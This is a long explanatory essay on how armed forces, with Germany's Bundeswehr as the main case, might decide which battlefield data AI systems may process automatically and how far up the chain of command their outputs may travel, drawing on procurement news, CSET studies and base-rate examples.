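# Deciding which military data may be processed automatically and to what level of the chain of command

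## What exactly has to be decided, and why now?

Military data processing turns reports from an armed force's sensors, units and informants into information a commander can use, such as a map of who is where, an estimate of what the enemy intends or a list of possible responses. Staff officers have traditionally done most of this work by hand. Drones, satellites and ground sensors now produce more data than those officers can read, and armed forces are buying AI systems to sort and interpret it and propose actions.

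A force that buys such a system must decide which kinds of data the software may process automatically, meaning turn into a new product without a person checking each item. It must also decide how far the results may travel or take effect along the chain of command, the line of authority from the political leadership down to the smallest unit. No armed force is known to have published a full answer. Germany is a useful case because it is choosing its system now and its officers have discussed the choice publicly.

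### The German programme

The German armed forces (the Bundeswehr) are evaluating 30 tools for speeding up battlefield decisions and aim to deploy "such a system" from 2027, according to The Straits Times' *German military evaluating 30 AI tools for introduction from 2027* (2026). Most of the tools come from German companies, and ChapsVision of France is among the few foreign bidders. Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads the Bundeswehr's cyber command, called the exercise a *Markterkundung*, a market survey of the kind a public buyer makes before awarding a contract. The 30 tools are candidates for the system the Bundeswehr wants, which would analyse battlefield data in real time. In September 2026 Daum told the business daily Handelsblatt that he was optimistic about having a prototype in the second quarter of 2027. He expects full service in 2028.

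Some outlets missed this distinction. The News International's *AI on battlefield?* (2026) reported that Germany would deploy all 30 tools from 2027, and Gamereactor's headline, *German military could use up to 30 AI tools from 2027*, gave the same impression. The error matters because thirty tools in service would suggest thirty fairly narrow jobs, each with its own data and users, and the Bundeswehr could set limits tool by tool. With a single system that draws on many sensors and serves many headquarters, the buyer has to set limits for everything at once or leave them to whoever configures the software. The Next Web's *Germany is evaluating 30 AI tools for its military* describes the thirty both as rivals for one role and as pieces that Germany is putting together. Both descriptions may be partly right, since firms can bid jointly.

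It is hard to tell how long the list is now. In April 2026, dpa-AFX's *Palantir-Aktie in Rot* named three suppliers (Almato and Orcrist from Germany, and ChapsVision) whose software the Bundeswehr would test over the summer for a military cloud, with a contract to follow at the end of the year. An insider quoted in cash.ch's *Wer kann Palantir in Europa ersetzen?* said a handful of options remained, less capable than the American market leader but able within a year to do 80 percent of what the Bundeswehr needs. None of these accounts explains how the three lists relate. Reuters' *Germany's military shuns Palantir for now, cyber chief tells Handelsblatt* (2026) reported that the market leader, Palantir's Maven Smart System, is excluded for now because Daum will not let industry staff into the national database.

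A separate project, Uranos KI, is closer to the front line. Hall, in *Surveillance AI for the Bundeswehr*, describes it as a way to combine and evaluate reconnaissance data from drones, satellites and radar stations. A Ukrainian news site's *German army preparing to introduce dozens of AI systems from 2027*, whose headline gets the thirty tools wrong, reports that the German parliament approved the purchase in December 2025. Two teams are competing for it, Airbus with the drone maker Quantum Systems and the defence start-up Helsing with ARX Robotics. Two combat battalions of the brigade Germany is building up in Lithuania should have a first version by mid-2027. Uranos is meant to shorten the time between detecting a target, telling the command about it and possibly firing. If both timetables hold, Germany will have one AI system with its battalions and the prototype of another in mid-2027,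 and the two may well use data from some of the same sensors.

### What officials have settled, and what they have left open

Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, the chief of the German army, has given the clearest German statement on the limits of AI's role. In March 2026 Sabine Siebold of Reuters reported what he had learned from visiting Ukrainian command posts. Software there uses four years of war data to work out how the enemy behaved in similar situations, and recommends countermeasures. Freuding thought AI could greatly speed up tasks that now occupy hundreds of people for days, but said it would only advise: "The task of taking analytical and balanced decisions will always remain with the human".

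That is firm about who decides, but much less specific about what information that person will have. According to cash.ch, Freuding himself asked at a conference in Berlin how secure the data are, who trains the AI systems, and how allies will get their different platforms to work together. Interviewed by Buschhaus and Stenglin for the broadcaster ZDF in *Bundeswehr erkennt KI-Risiko*, Daum said that nobody can master the flood of information without AI and that Germany needs to keep control of the system. Moise (2026), in *Germania testează 30 de sisteme AI*, adds that the Bundeswehr wants checks on whether data are authentic and results reliable before either enters a military decision, but does not say who would make those checks or in which headquarters.

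These are sensible concerns, but they do not establish which data may be processed automatically or up to what level of command. Some of the answer may not be public. The public version of *Künstliche Intelligenz*, the German defence ministry's concept paper on developing, introducing and using AI, is based largely on a classified one.

The US Department of Defense has been interested in automated data processing for command since at least the 1960s, according to a 2022 essay in E-International Relations. In the 1980s the Pentagon's research agency ran a decade-long programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative, to build battle-management systems that would process combat data and help commanders understand complex situations. Such products are now in service. cash.ch reports that US forces used Maven in the war against Iran and that NATO declared it ready for all routine operations in June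 2026. France plans to roll out a first version of its own platform, Arcadia, in mid-2027, the Netherlands wants a European alternative within two years, and Helsing believes it could supply the Lithuania brigade with its new Clarity software within months.

The practical reason for asking now is that a system arrives with settings that determine which feeds it reads, who sees the output, and what it does without human approval. Until somebody changes them, those settings are the policy, whether or not anyone with the authority to make policy has reviewed them.

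### Levels of war, echelons and staffs

Armed forces have two scales for measuring how far up the chain of command data may be processed automatically. The first is the levels of war. The tactical level covers fighting individual engagements, the operational level covers arranging engagements into a campaign, and the strategic level covers choosing the war's aims and the resources for it.

The other ladder is the chain of command, whose steps are called echelons. Sizes vary between armies, but a company has somewhat more than a hundred soldiers, a battalion several hundred and a brigade a few thousand. The brigade in Lithuania is to have around 5,000 soldiers and civilian employees, as Buschhaus and Stenglin report. The ladder then continues through the division, the corps and the theatre headquarters, which runs a whole region, to the ministry and the government. The two ladders match only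 loosely. Companies and battalions do tactical work and a ministry does strategic work, but a company that opens fire across a border in peacetime can cause a strategic event in a few seconds.

A commander from battalion upward has a staff of officers and soldiers who collect reports, keep the map current, estimate what the enemy will do, work out options, check whether there is fuel and ammunition for them, and write the orders. The staff prepares nearly everything the commander decides on. Systems such as Maven do staff work, so the question of what they may do differs from the better-known question of what an autonomous weapon may do.

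Each headquarters in the chain of command condenses the reports it passes up and adds detail to the orders it passes down. Suppose a company reports three tanks at a crossroads. The battalion, with similar reports from two other companies, tells the brigade that an enemy company is probing its left flank. The division hears of a probable advance on one axis, and the corps commander sees one arrow among several on a map and never learns of the crossroads. In the other direction, an order to "delay the enemy east of the river" becomes, a few echelons lower, an order for one company to hold a particular wood until a particular hour. Software in any headquarters therefore affects what the people above it know and what the people below it have to do.

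Digital networks let data skip levels of the chain of command. A drone's video can appear on a company commander's tablet and on a screen at corps headquarters at the same moment. A general may therefore see video that no one else has reviewed, whereas a report passed up level by level would have been seen by several people first.

### Why neither question answers the other

Suppose a force rules that software may process drone video automatically, and the software reports twelve armoured vehicles moving west. A company commander moves his soldiers into cover, and if the report is wrong, they lose an hour. A corps commander may send his only reserve to meet the vehicles. A minister may take the same report as evidence that an invasion has begun. The rule permits all three uses without distinguishing between them.

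Suppose the force instead decides the level first and rules that no unchecked machine output may go higher than brigade. A brigade headquarters receives drone video, radar plots, intercepted radio traffic, notes from the questioning of prisoners, fuel returns and the medical records of its own wounded. The limit applies equally to all of these, so the brigade may still feed any of them to the software, including data that the software processes badly or should not process at all.

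The two rules are hard to merge into a single scale on which harmless data goes high and risky data stays low. A ministry can add up a whole army's fuel returns automatically with little danger, even though a ministry is the highest level data can reach. A video of men beside a farmhouse needs great care even at the lowest echelon if the next step is to fire a mortar. The danger depends on the data and its use together, so the two questions are not fully independent. An error rate that a company can tolerate may be intolerable higher up, so data can only be judged "suitable" for a particular user.

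The answer is therefore a grid of data types against echelons. Ten types of data and seven echelons make 70 combinations, or 280 if the rule also has to distinguish four stages of processing. No force will write 280 rules, let alone train soldiers to follow them, so it needs a short set of criteria that covers most of the grid.

The phrase "up to which level" is also ambiguous. It can mean the highest level at which people see machine output, or the highest level at which that output takes effect without a further human decision. Freuding's promise covers only the second, so it would still allow a minister to be shown a map that software drew and no one checked.

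### Four stages, each of which a force can automate separately

Processing has four stages. The first is gathering data, which involves pointing sensors and recording, selecting and transmitting what they detect. The second is interpreting the data to produce statements about the world, such as "this is a howitzer". The third is recommending or choosing an action, and the fourth is carrying it out.

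Each stage can be more or less automatic, and a force can set the degree differently at each one. At the choosing stage, for instance, software might list every option it finds, narrow them to three, propose one for approval, act unless a person objects within a minute, or act and report afterwards. A system that interprets video with no human involvement but recommends nothing is fully automatic in interpreting but not in choosing. A contract or speech that gives such a system a single level of autonomy is probably leaving something out.

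Soldiers know a similar sequence as the OODA loop, for observe, orient, decide and act. Metis' *Künstliche Intelligenz in Streitkräften* (2024), a study from the Bundeswehr's university in Munich, uses it to sketch an idealised military use of AI, then discusses the risks through two figures from myth. In "centaur" warfare a human head directs a mechanical body, while in "minotaur" warfare the machine is the head and people are the body. A force that keeps AI advisory-only can still drift toward minotaur warfare, because this doesn't require automating the last stage. If software gathers and interprets information and recommends actions, soldiers who approve and carry them out under time pressure do little of the thinking themselves.

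### One drone video, from image to order

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a small drone flies along a road behind the enemy's front line, filming at 25 frames a second. An hour's flight yields 90,000 images. One operator can watch one drone's video, but a brigade with fifty drones in the air would need fifty operators watching constantly.

**Image.** A person or software has to select what to record and send, particularly if the radio link is weak. Software on the drone may transmit only the frames in which an object moves. A human operator can also be involved at this stage, steering the camera and directing it to look again. No one further along sees the images that stay on the drone.

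**Detection.** A vision model marks shapes in the frames and gives each a score, say 0.83 for "tracked vehicle". It passes on those above a threshold that somebody chose. Suppose the road holds 1,000 objects, of which 20 are military vehicles, and the model finds 90 percent of these while wrongly flagging 2 percent of everything else. It then reports 18 real vehicles and about 20 false ones. An analyst can check those 38 images and discard the false alarms, but she can't recover the two vehicles the model missed, because nothing on her list points to them. A lower threshold might catch one of the two but also flag 10 percent of the other objects, leaving her with 117 images to check, 98 of them false alarms. Whoever sets the threshold, possibly a contractor who has met neither the commander nor the analyst, is deciding how many vehicles the commander won't hear about in order to save the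 analyst time.

Software builds a **track** by joining successive detections, perhaps with radar returns, into one object with a position, speed and direction. It can swap the identities of two trucks that pass under the same trees. A person at this point can compare the track with the video if the system has kept the video and a record of where each detection came from (its provenance).

**Proposed target.** At this stage, the statement changes from a measurement, such as "A tracked vehicle is moving west at 30 kilometres an hour", to a judgement, such as "This is an enemy howitzer and worth striking". That judgement depends on much that was never in the video, such as where friendly units are, what equipment the enemy has, which nearby buildings are protected, and what the commander has said matters most. An intelligence or targeting officer could be placed at this stage, with a legal adviser.

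To make a recommendation, the system matches the target with a weapon in range, checks ammunition and flight time, and ranks the result against other targets. The operations staff can examine the ranking properly only if they also see the lower-ranked options.

**Order.** Either an authorized person releases the strike, or software sends the instruction straight to the gun. Under Freuding's rule, there is always a soldier at this point. The vehicle may have moved on by now, so the soldier has reason to act quickly.

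A person could therefore check the material at six points. Checking at all six would restore the bottleneck that the force bought the software to remove. Checking only at the last would leave all the work to someone who has the least time and sees the most condensed material. Most arrangements will fall somewhere between the two.

After the third step, the track may instead go to the division's map and from there to the corps, where nobody intends to shoot at that particular vehicle. It becomes one of several hundred symbols that a general uses to judge where the enemy is strong. No one proposes a target here, so the human check on weapons release never applies. If the track is wrong, nothing in the advisory-only rule requires anyone to catch the error. This seems a serious gap in what officials present as the main safeguard, and it widens with every echelon that uses the same map.

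### A decision as the output of a process

The essay in E-International Relations makes this point more generally. It argues that decisions are the outputs of processes, which US doctrine recognises by prescribing a "Military Decision-Making Process" with set steps. Debates about military AI tend instead to treat a decision as a single moment, with a human either in charge of it or absent. But changing an early input can change the decision, even if the same person makes it. On this view, a force may have given up significant human control by changing how it reaches decisions, without moving the formal power to decide.

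The essay's best evidence is a planning device called the decision point, a place and time in an operation at which the commander or staff expects to make a key decision. Because the decision must be quick, the staff works out the courses of action beforehand and enters them in a decision support matrix, essentially a spreadsheet that ties events to responses. For example, a row might pair an enemy brigade crossing the river before dark with committing the reserve. During the operation, the staff watches for the event.

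In that arrangement, the commander has approved the row days before the decisive moment, in calm conditions. All that remains is to establish whether an enemy brigade has in fact crossed the river, which is interpretation, the stage armies are keenest to automate. If software reports that the condition is met, the report largely settles the decision to commit the reserve, even if the software recommends nothing. The commander can still refuse, but he would be departing from his own plan because of a doubt about data he has not seen. The essay notes that some scholars of command already regarded decision points as rigid when people did the watching.

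A serious objection to the process argument is that human staffs have always filtered what reaches the commander. A tired captain who leaves a report off the evening briefing shapes the general's decision just as surely as a detection threshold does, yet nobody concludes that the captain is in command. Early automation does influence the outcome, but the process argument does not show that this influence is for the worse. In some headquarters, a consistent machine may well be an improvement on the captain.

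Automatic processing does change how a commander can find out why information was left out. A general can ask a captain why he dropped a report. Software could in principle leave a better record, since it can log every frame it discards, but only if the buyer asks for the log. A paper from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, makes a related point about the Bundeswehr's planning process, whose strict sequence allows others, inside the force and among the public, to trace and check military action. The paper asks whether people can still see how a decision was reached once technical aids enter that sequence, and whether the human or the machine is deciding. It raises these questions on behalf of both the legislature and the subordinate who has to obey. Automation can also repeat an error more widely, because captains have different blind spots, while the same model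 with the same threshold will miss the same vehicle in every headquarters that uses it.

The word "decide" is ambiguous here. Buschhaus and Stenglin write that Palantir's system can register several hundred targets at once and decide within seconds which of them to attack. If the software reduces several hundred candidates to a short ranked list, the person who signs has chosen only among the few on that list, even though the company or an officer might object that the system only proposes. Freuding's formula covers both a brigade that works this way and one in which a sergeant watches every video from beginning to end and brings the general a handwritten note.

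## Which kinds of battlefield data suit automatic processing?

Automatic processing is most reliable when good data is plentiful and people can say beforehand what they want from the result. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that war often lacks both conditions, so an army that relies more on AI will also depend more on its people. These two conditions give a first, rough way to sort battlefield data.

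### Good data and clear goals

Machine learning has made prediction easier. Goldfarb and Lindsay use the word in its statistical sense of filling in missing information from the information available, so it covers recognising a howitzer in a blurred image as well as estimating when a gearbox will fail. A decision also needs judgment, which means settling how much each outcome is worth. More video would not settle how bad it would be to hit a farmer's tractor compared with leaving a howitzer to fire for another hour.

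*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) gives a fuller version of the scheme, dividing a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. These correspond fairly closely to gathering, interpreting, choosing and carrying out. The match is loosest at choosing, because software can rank options only after somebody has given it values to rank them by. A quartermaster can often write those values down in advance, for example by ordering that shells go from the nearest stocked depot to any battery with less than a day's supply. That one judgment then applies to thousands of deliveries. A rule for striking vehicles near a clinic would have to cover so many situations that somebody has to judge each case as it comes.

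Goldfarb and Lindsay combine the supply of data with the difficulty of the judgment, and give an example for each combination:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgment easy to define** | Machines have the advantage (logistics and administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Judgment difficult** | People and machines work together (intelligence and planning) | People have the advantage (strategy and command) |

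Buyers are probably most likely to be misled when the goal is clear but the data is sparse. Enemy rocket launchers, for instance, are rare and their crews hide them, so software built to find and destroy them would have poor information. The task still sounds ideal for a machine because everyone agrees on the aim and a contractor can write it into a specification. Goldfarb and Lindsay give the example of an autonomous weapon that fires on civilians or friendly troops after a false detection.

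In intelligence work, sensors and reporting systems supply plenty of data, but the labels may be missing or misleading, and a change of mission can make last month's data irrelevant. People can use AI there if they keep guiding and auditing it, but this oversight uses up some of the labour the software was supposed to save.

The scheme sets no threshold at which sparse data become plentiful, and it sorts whole branches of staff work rather than individual data feeds. It also predates current language models, which read untidy text far better than the software armies could buy in 2020. Because these models can use a mechanic's handwritten note as data, some paperwork probably now belongs in the plentiful category, but they can't supply observations that nobody made. An enemy can also change which category a task belongs in. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a capable adversary to change a problem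 once AI gets good at solving it.

### What can be wrong with the data

*AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) offers commanders a more detailed set of checks. It was written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

Weather forecasters have huge numbers of accurate measurements, taken in the same atmosphere whose behaviour they want to predict, and they understand the physics. Even so, they can forecast reliably only about a week ahead. Data on human behaviour are much poorer, because opinions and plans are visible only indirectly, through words and actions, and follow no physical law. Simulated data can fill gaps for missiles or tanks, since engineers can check those simulations against tests, but for almost any social or political question they may not help.

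Data are skewed when what reaches the computer differs systematically from what is on the battlefield. A unit with a bad radio link disappears from the map. A sensor that floods the system with reports from one area makes that area look more important, and Probasco and colleagues point out that this misleads people as well as computers. Suppose a brigade has ten drones above the northern road and one above the southern road. Software that only counts vehicles will place the enemy's main effort in the north. An officer who knows where the drones are can correct for that, and so could the software if it had the flight plans. Enemy concealment is harder to correct for because nobody knows what is missing from the data.

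Some questions have too few past cases for AI to learn from. An analyst may have millions of social-media posts about unrest but at most a few hundred uprisings to compare them with. Adversaries also make data scarce by concealing their most valuable weapons, which are often rare to begin with. In such cases, Probasco and colleagues rate traditional intelligence analysis above AI because an analyst can draw on context from outside the dataset.

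Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect data. After thousands of tosses, a person can be almost sure that a coin is fair and still be unable to predict the next one. Probasco and colleagues see the same kind of uncertainty in what an enemy will do next. More sensors can show a corps where the enemy's reserve is, but not where it will go if the enemy commander hasn't decided yet.

Finally, data that suits one place may not suit another. A model that learned to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston may do badly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. The Ukrainian software that Freuding described draws on an unusually rich record of four years of war. But it covers only one enemy in one war, and a German brigade in Lithuania couldn't assume that the same patterns hold there. Predicting human behaviour is also the sort of task for which Probasco and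 colleagues want extra scrutiny.

### Ammunition deliveries and air sorties

*Beyond Targeting*, another CSET paper (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), examines two less publicised jobs that look well suited to AI. Its benchmark is the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. This comparison of headcount doesn't show whether the 20 chose targets any better or worse.

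The first job is keeping artillery supplied with ammunition. Planners forecast how much the guns will fire, collect stock reports, draw up an order and arrange its delivery. Software would need the forecasts, the stocks with firing units, in depots and in transit, the available trucks, crews and escorts, and the condition and danger of each route. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect that software with all this data would produce a delivery plan in minutes and keep a draft order up to date for a commander to approve. They also note that the stock reports are reputed to be incomplete and inaccurate.

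The other job is the joint air tasking cycle, which turns a commander's guidance into a day of air sorties. It takes 72 hours because planners must match hundreds of targets with weapons, aircraft, crews and refuelling tankers, and one late change can disrupt the rest of the plan. The software would need data on the readiness of each aircraft, the qualifications of each crew member, the weapons at each location, and the available fuel and tankers. In one of the paper's examples, it finds two suitable F-35s with pilots but can't confirm that those pilots are qualified to fire the missile in question, because the squadron keeps that record.

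Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco project that scheduling the aircraft, which now takes 12 to 18 hours, could take only a few. Staff would then only review and approve the orders the software wrote. The paper gives no new figure for the whole cycle, and it leaves the choice of weapon for each target to experienced people.

Automation could also make this process safer. Staffs have mostly kept target lists in spreadsheets, and separate copies stop matching over time. A clerical error can kill civilians if a planner works from an old copy after a target has moved to the no-strike list.

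All of these gains are projections, since neither system exists, and the estimates rely on the success of UPS, FedEx and Amazon in routing parcels. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge that UPS doesn't deliver off-road or in contested territory. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Lindsay urges caution more broadly because commercial AI benefits from institutional conditions that war may not provide. *The More Dismal Science* (Lindsay, 2024) lists currencies, contracts and courts among the institutions that commerce relies on. A parcel firm's customers also have no reason to mislead it, whereas an artillery battery that fears running out may report fewer shells than it has.

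The main obstacle in both cases is access to data, which individual units keep in spreadsheets, slides and notebooks. Goldfarb and Lindsay use logistics as their example of plentiful data, yet software would find little of it today. An armed force can improve access by ordering its own battalions to count their shells, report them in a standard format and accept inspections, but it has no such power over the enemy's battalions.

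### Seven kinds of data compared

The table below applies these tests to seven common kinds of data. The grades are estimates because no armed force is known to have published the measurements needed to determine them.

| Kind of data | Volume | Ease of checking | Speed of ageing | Exposure to deception | Cost of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own fuel, ammunition and maintenance records | Moderate | Easy: somebody can go and count | Hours to days | Low, unless the enemy gets into the network | Usually delay or waste |
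| Imagery and video | Very high | Fair: a person can look again | Minutes for vehicles, years for bridges | High: camouflage and decoys | Low for mapping, very high for strikes |
| Radar and electronic signals | Very high | Hard without a specialist or another sensor | Seconds to minutes | High: jamming and false signals | Very high in air defence |
| Intercepted speech and text | High | Hard: dialect, code words, missing context | Hours to days | High if the speakers suspect a listener | Moderate for sifting, high for conclusions |
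| Reports from human sources | Low | Very hard | Days to weeks | High: lies, hearsay, honest mistakes | High, sometimes for the source as well |
| Personal data about civilians | Potentially very high | Hard: the person concerned can't correct it | Hours for location, years for identity | Moderate: fighters can pose as civilians | Very high for individuals |
| Statements of intent and orders | Low | Easy for one's own, very hard for the enemy's | Until the next order | Low for one's own, very high for the enemy's | Very high |

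Records of a force's own fuel, ammunition and maintenance suit automatic processing best, largely because mistakes are soon noticed. If software sends shells to a battery that is already full, someone will probably complain within hours. The force can then work out the error rate and improve the system. Mistakes in identifying targets can be harder to detect, because after a strike the wreck may be too badly burnt, or too far behind enemy lines, for anyone to learn whether it was a launcher. Secrecy is a separate matter, since a highly classified fuel return can still suit automatic processing.

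Imagery and video arrive in such large quantities that automatic processing is tempting. Software can discard empty frames, detect changes along a road and count vehicles. Whether it can identify the vehicles depends on its training data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe image classifiers that were trained on winter or European scenes and then had to find tanks in a desert, and others that were trained on sharp images when combat might supply only coarse ones. Classifiers can also assign high confidence to wrong answers, so a score of 0.83 for "tracked vehicle" doesn't guarantee that 83 in 100 such detections are right.

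Radar and electronic signals provide two kinds of information that need separate rules. Position, speed and direction follow from physics, as does a ballistic missile's point of impact, which Probasco and colleagues give as an example of a well-founded prediction. A transmitter's identity is less certain because an enemy can imitate the transmitter, move it or switch it off.

Signals can also go out of date before a person has time to check them. The US Navy's Close-In Weapons System, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, can fire on its own, but crews enable that setting only under strict conditions and a well-known protocol. Firing is automated because time is short, and the conditions partly make up for the lack of human checking.

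Intercepted speech and text often go unexamined unless a machine processes them. The Decoder reports that human analysts can examine at most 4 percent of intelligence material and, citing the Wall Street Journal, that Israeli services increasingly relied on AI to sift intercepts from Iran. Sifting by software seems defensible even with a fairly high error rate, since most of what it misses would have gone unexamined anyway, although it does determine which material the analysts see.

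Summarising is riskier. Probasco and colleagues warn that language models confidently invent facts and make up reasons that match what the user expects. They also doubt that a tool tuned to one dialect of Arabic would work across the Middle East. A machine summary should at least link to the recording, so that a linguist can check it.

Reports from informants, prisoners and patrols are few, and their value depends on facts outside the text, such as how the source got the information and whether the source was right last time. Software can translate and index the reports and flag contradictions, but a dataset rarely contains the context needed to grade the source. Because there are so few reports, officers lose little time by reading them all.

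Personal data about civilians may be poor evidence even when it is abundant. The users of a social-media platform may not resemble the wider population, and what they post may not match what they do. Data with some of these flaws can still be used to estimate how many people remain in a town when planning an evacuation. It is not reliable enough to score individuals as likely fighters, because there are few confirmed cases to learn from and fighters have strong reasons to look like everyone else.

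A force's own orders are reliable data in that their author can explain what they mean. Software can check that times and map references agree, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think it could generate the daily air tasking order, which has a rigid format designed for computers. An order such as "Delay the enemy east of the river" is harder to process because it doesn't specify how many casualties are acceptable to achieve the delay.

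Enemy intentions are the hardest to assess automatically, because they may not have formed yet and the enemy may have planted the evidence. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve strategic planning and short-term political forecasting but not to eliminate strategic surprise. Obstacles such as gaps in collection, corrupted data and spoofing often leave too little reliable data for a forecast.

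### One detector, two jobs

Even within one kind of data, the reliability of the output depends on what the force is looking for. Take a detector that flags 95 percent of the things it should flag (its sensitivity) and ignores 95 percent of the things it should ignore (its specificity). Suppose it scans 10,000 objects, of which 100 are rocket launchers. It flags 95 of the launchers, but it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 9,900 other objects, or 495. An officer therefore receives 590 alarms, of which only 16 percent are right.

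Suppose a maintenance unit uses a detector with the same sensitivity and specificity on 10,000 trucks, of which 2,000 are about to break down. It flags 1,900 of those and 400 healthy ones, so 83 percent of its alarms are right.

The detector is equally good in both jobs, but the base rate differs. This is the share of objects that are what the detector is meant to find, and it is 1 in 100 for the launchers and 1 in 5 for the failing trucks. For its launcher alarms to be right 83 percent of the time, the detector could wrongly flag only about 20 of the other 9,900 objects, a specificity of 99.8 percent. A buyer therefore learns little from a supplier's claim of "95 percent accuracy" without knowing the base rate. In war the buyer often can't know it, because the enemy decides how many launchers to bring.

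Errors about launchers can also do more harm than errors about trucks. Wrongly flagging a truck for repair wastes perhaps an hour of a mechanic's time, and a truck whose fault is missed breaks down on the road. Wrongly identifying a vehicle as a launcher may kill whoever is in it, and a launcher that goes undetected may fire.

Checking each alarm with another sensor could reduce the number of false alarms. If a radar with the same sensitivity and specificity examined the 590 alarms and made its errors independently, about 90 launchers and 25 false alarms would remain. About 78 percent of the remaining alarms would then be correct, but about five more launchers would be missed. The two sensors' errors may well not be independent when the enemy is trying to deceive, because a good decoy has both the shape and the radar return of a launcher and could fool both.

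Whether data suits automatic processing depends on the task as well as on who uses the output. A force could let software count lorries in drone video of a road but still require a person to check every launcher it identifies before anyone proposes an attack. Ammunition records may be good enough for planning deliveries but poor evidence of whether a battalion is willing to keep fighting.

### Fifteen hundred targets a day

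The US Army is preparing to handle so many targets that checking each one would be very difficult. In February 2026, Brigadier General Stephen Carpenter briefed reporters on Dynamic Front, an exercise in which NATO allies rehearse long-range artillery and missile fire in Europe. He said his headquarters must be able to develop, track and pass on at least 1,500 targets every 24 hours, or slightly more than one a minute (Wright, 2026, *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Carpenter*). His deputy, Colonel Jeff Pickler, said this number was beyond human capacity and that the answer was AI and automation.

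The figure of 1,500 targets a day is a goal, and the exercise did not show that the Army can reach it. Army Times' *US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1500 targets daily* (2026) describes the figure as a projection informed by the war in Ukraine. But when a reporter asked where the numbers came from, Carpenter tied only the 600 to 1,200 missiles and drones his command must be able to intercept each day to Ukraine. He explained the 1,500 by a wish for "dominance" over an adversary. The workload that makes automation look unavoidable is therefore partly the Army's choice.

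Pickler's unit is developing a system to find, develop, attack and assess these targets, and people still check its work at several steps. He wants its results on 100 target sets to match those of a room full of analysts 90 to 95 percent of the time. According to Wright's transcript, he called the training "pretty successful" so far but said the systems were still in beta, and he didn't say how often the results match now. He intends to fully automate many of the processes by the 2027 exercise.

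Comparing the software's output with analysts' judgments is a reasonable way to find gross faults, but it doesn't measure whether the analysts are right. If a decoy fools both the analysts and the software, the comparison won't reveal the error.

High agreement is also easy to reach when targets are rare. In the launcher example, a program that never flagged anything would agree with flawless analysts on 99 percent of the objects while missing every launcher. The detector with 95 percent sensitivity and specificity would agree with them on 95 percent, the top of Pickler's range, even though 84 percent of its alarms were false. Pickler did not say what his 100 target sets would contain. If analysts had already removed the ordinary objects, his standard would be more demanding than this comparison suggests.

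If the rate applied to each target, disagreement of 5 to 10 percent would mean 75 to 150 disputed cases a day. The percentage doesn't show how serious they are. The software might have left out an empty truck or added a hospital's generator. A more informative trial would place known vehicles and decoys on a training range, give the same feeds to the software and the analysts, and count the misses and false alarms of each. The Army could do this in an exercise, though an enemy's decoys might be better than its own.

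## How do secrecy and ownership limit what a machine may read?

Data that suits automatic processing may still be off limits to the software. An army's fuel and ammunition records, for example, may be on a network where the software doesn't run, or they may reveal a secret when combined. Officials wrote most secrecy rules for human readers, who read a few documents at a time and can say why they need them. Those rules are hard to apply to software that serves a whole headquarters.

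### Grades, need-to-know and separate networks

A security classification grades information by the harm its disclosure would do. *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three levels for the United States. Officials mark information Confidential if they expect its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage.

A clearance lets a person read material up to a certain grade, but only the items they need for their work, a condition called need-to-know. A logistics officer with a Secret clearance, for example, should not read Secret reports from an informant. One officer's needs are fairly easy to define, but software that answers questions for everyone in a headquarters could plausibly need everything. If the force gives the software everything, need-to-know has to be enforced later, for each person who asks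 it a question.

Armed forces keep separate computer networks for different classification levels. American forces use NIPRNet for unclassified material, SIPRNet for Secret and JWICS for Top Secret intelligence. Software on the Secret network may be able to import unclassified fuel reports, but its output, even a delivery timetable that truck drivers need on an unclassified tablet, stays on that network until somebody approves its release.

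In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies to run their AI models on its classified networks, Just Security reports. Installing a model on a classified network does not determine which data it may read. Robert Shaffer, deputy director of intelligence at US Space Command, said the hardest part was using AI in the right enclave (a closed-off part of a network) and giving it access to the material it needs, according to GovCIO Media's *Military Leaders Say AI Needs Better Data to Reach the Battlefield*.

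Another marking, releasability, limits which countries may receive an item. The Pentagon's cyber defence command wants networks that would let an American rifleman request fire from a foreign destroyer, and FedTech (2025) reports that these networks need data tags to control what allied users can see. Allies also restrict the data they share. Under Executive Order 13526, information from a foreign government keeps its original marking or gets an American one that protects it at least as well. Software in a multinational headquarters therefore has to follow several countries' rules.

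### How harmless records can reveal a deployment

To see the aggregation problem, suppose an unclassified network holds a battalion's fuel orders, leave records and rail bookings. In one week the battalion orders twice its usual diesel, cancels all leave from the 12th and books 40 flat wagons to a port for the 15th. Each record could have a routine explanation, such as an exercise or an inspection. Together they suggest which unit is leaving, when and by what route.

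An invented example shows how quickly combined records can reveal a deployment. Suppose the battalion deploys in 20 weeks out of 1,000, and all three signs appear before every deployment. Each sign also appears by chance in a tenth of the 980 ordinary weeks. One sign then turns up in about 98 ordinary weeks, a given pair in about 10 and all three in about one. Someone who sees one sign can put the chance of a deployment at only 17 percent. Two signs raise it to 67 percent and three to 95 percent, provided the innocent causes are independent of one another.

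Intelligence officers have always combined scraps in this way, and armed forces worried about it before language models existed. The US Navy told the officials who classify its information to consider the problem because of the volume of data on its networks, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Navy Captain Xavier Lugo, who led the Pentagon's task force on generative AI, thought language models would make the problem worse because they work faster and on far more information. In DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* (2024), he described how someone could combine scraps to learn where a unit will be and when. He was confident in this theory but didn't claim to have seen such a leak, and he doubted that people could tell whether a secret produced by a model was real.

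Secrecy restricts some of the data that suits machines best. A table of fuel returns by unit and date, for instance, could show an enemy which part of the army is about to move.

### Who grades the output?

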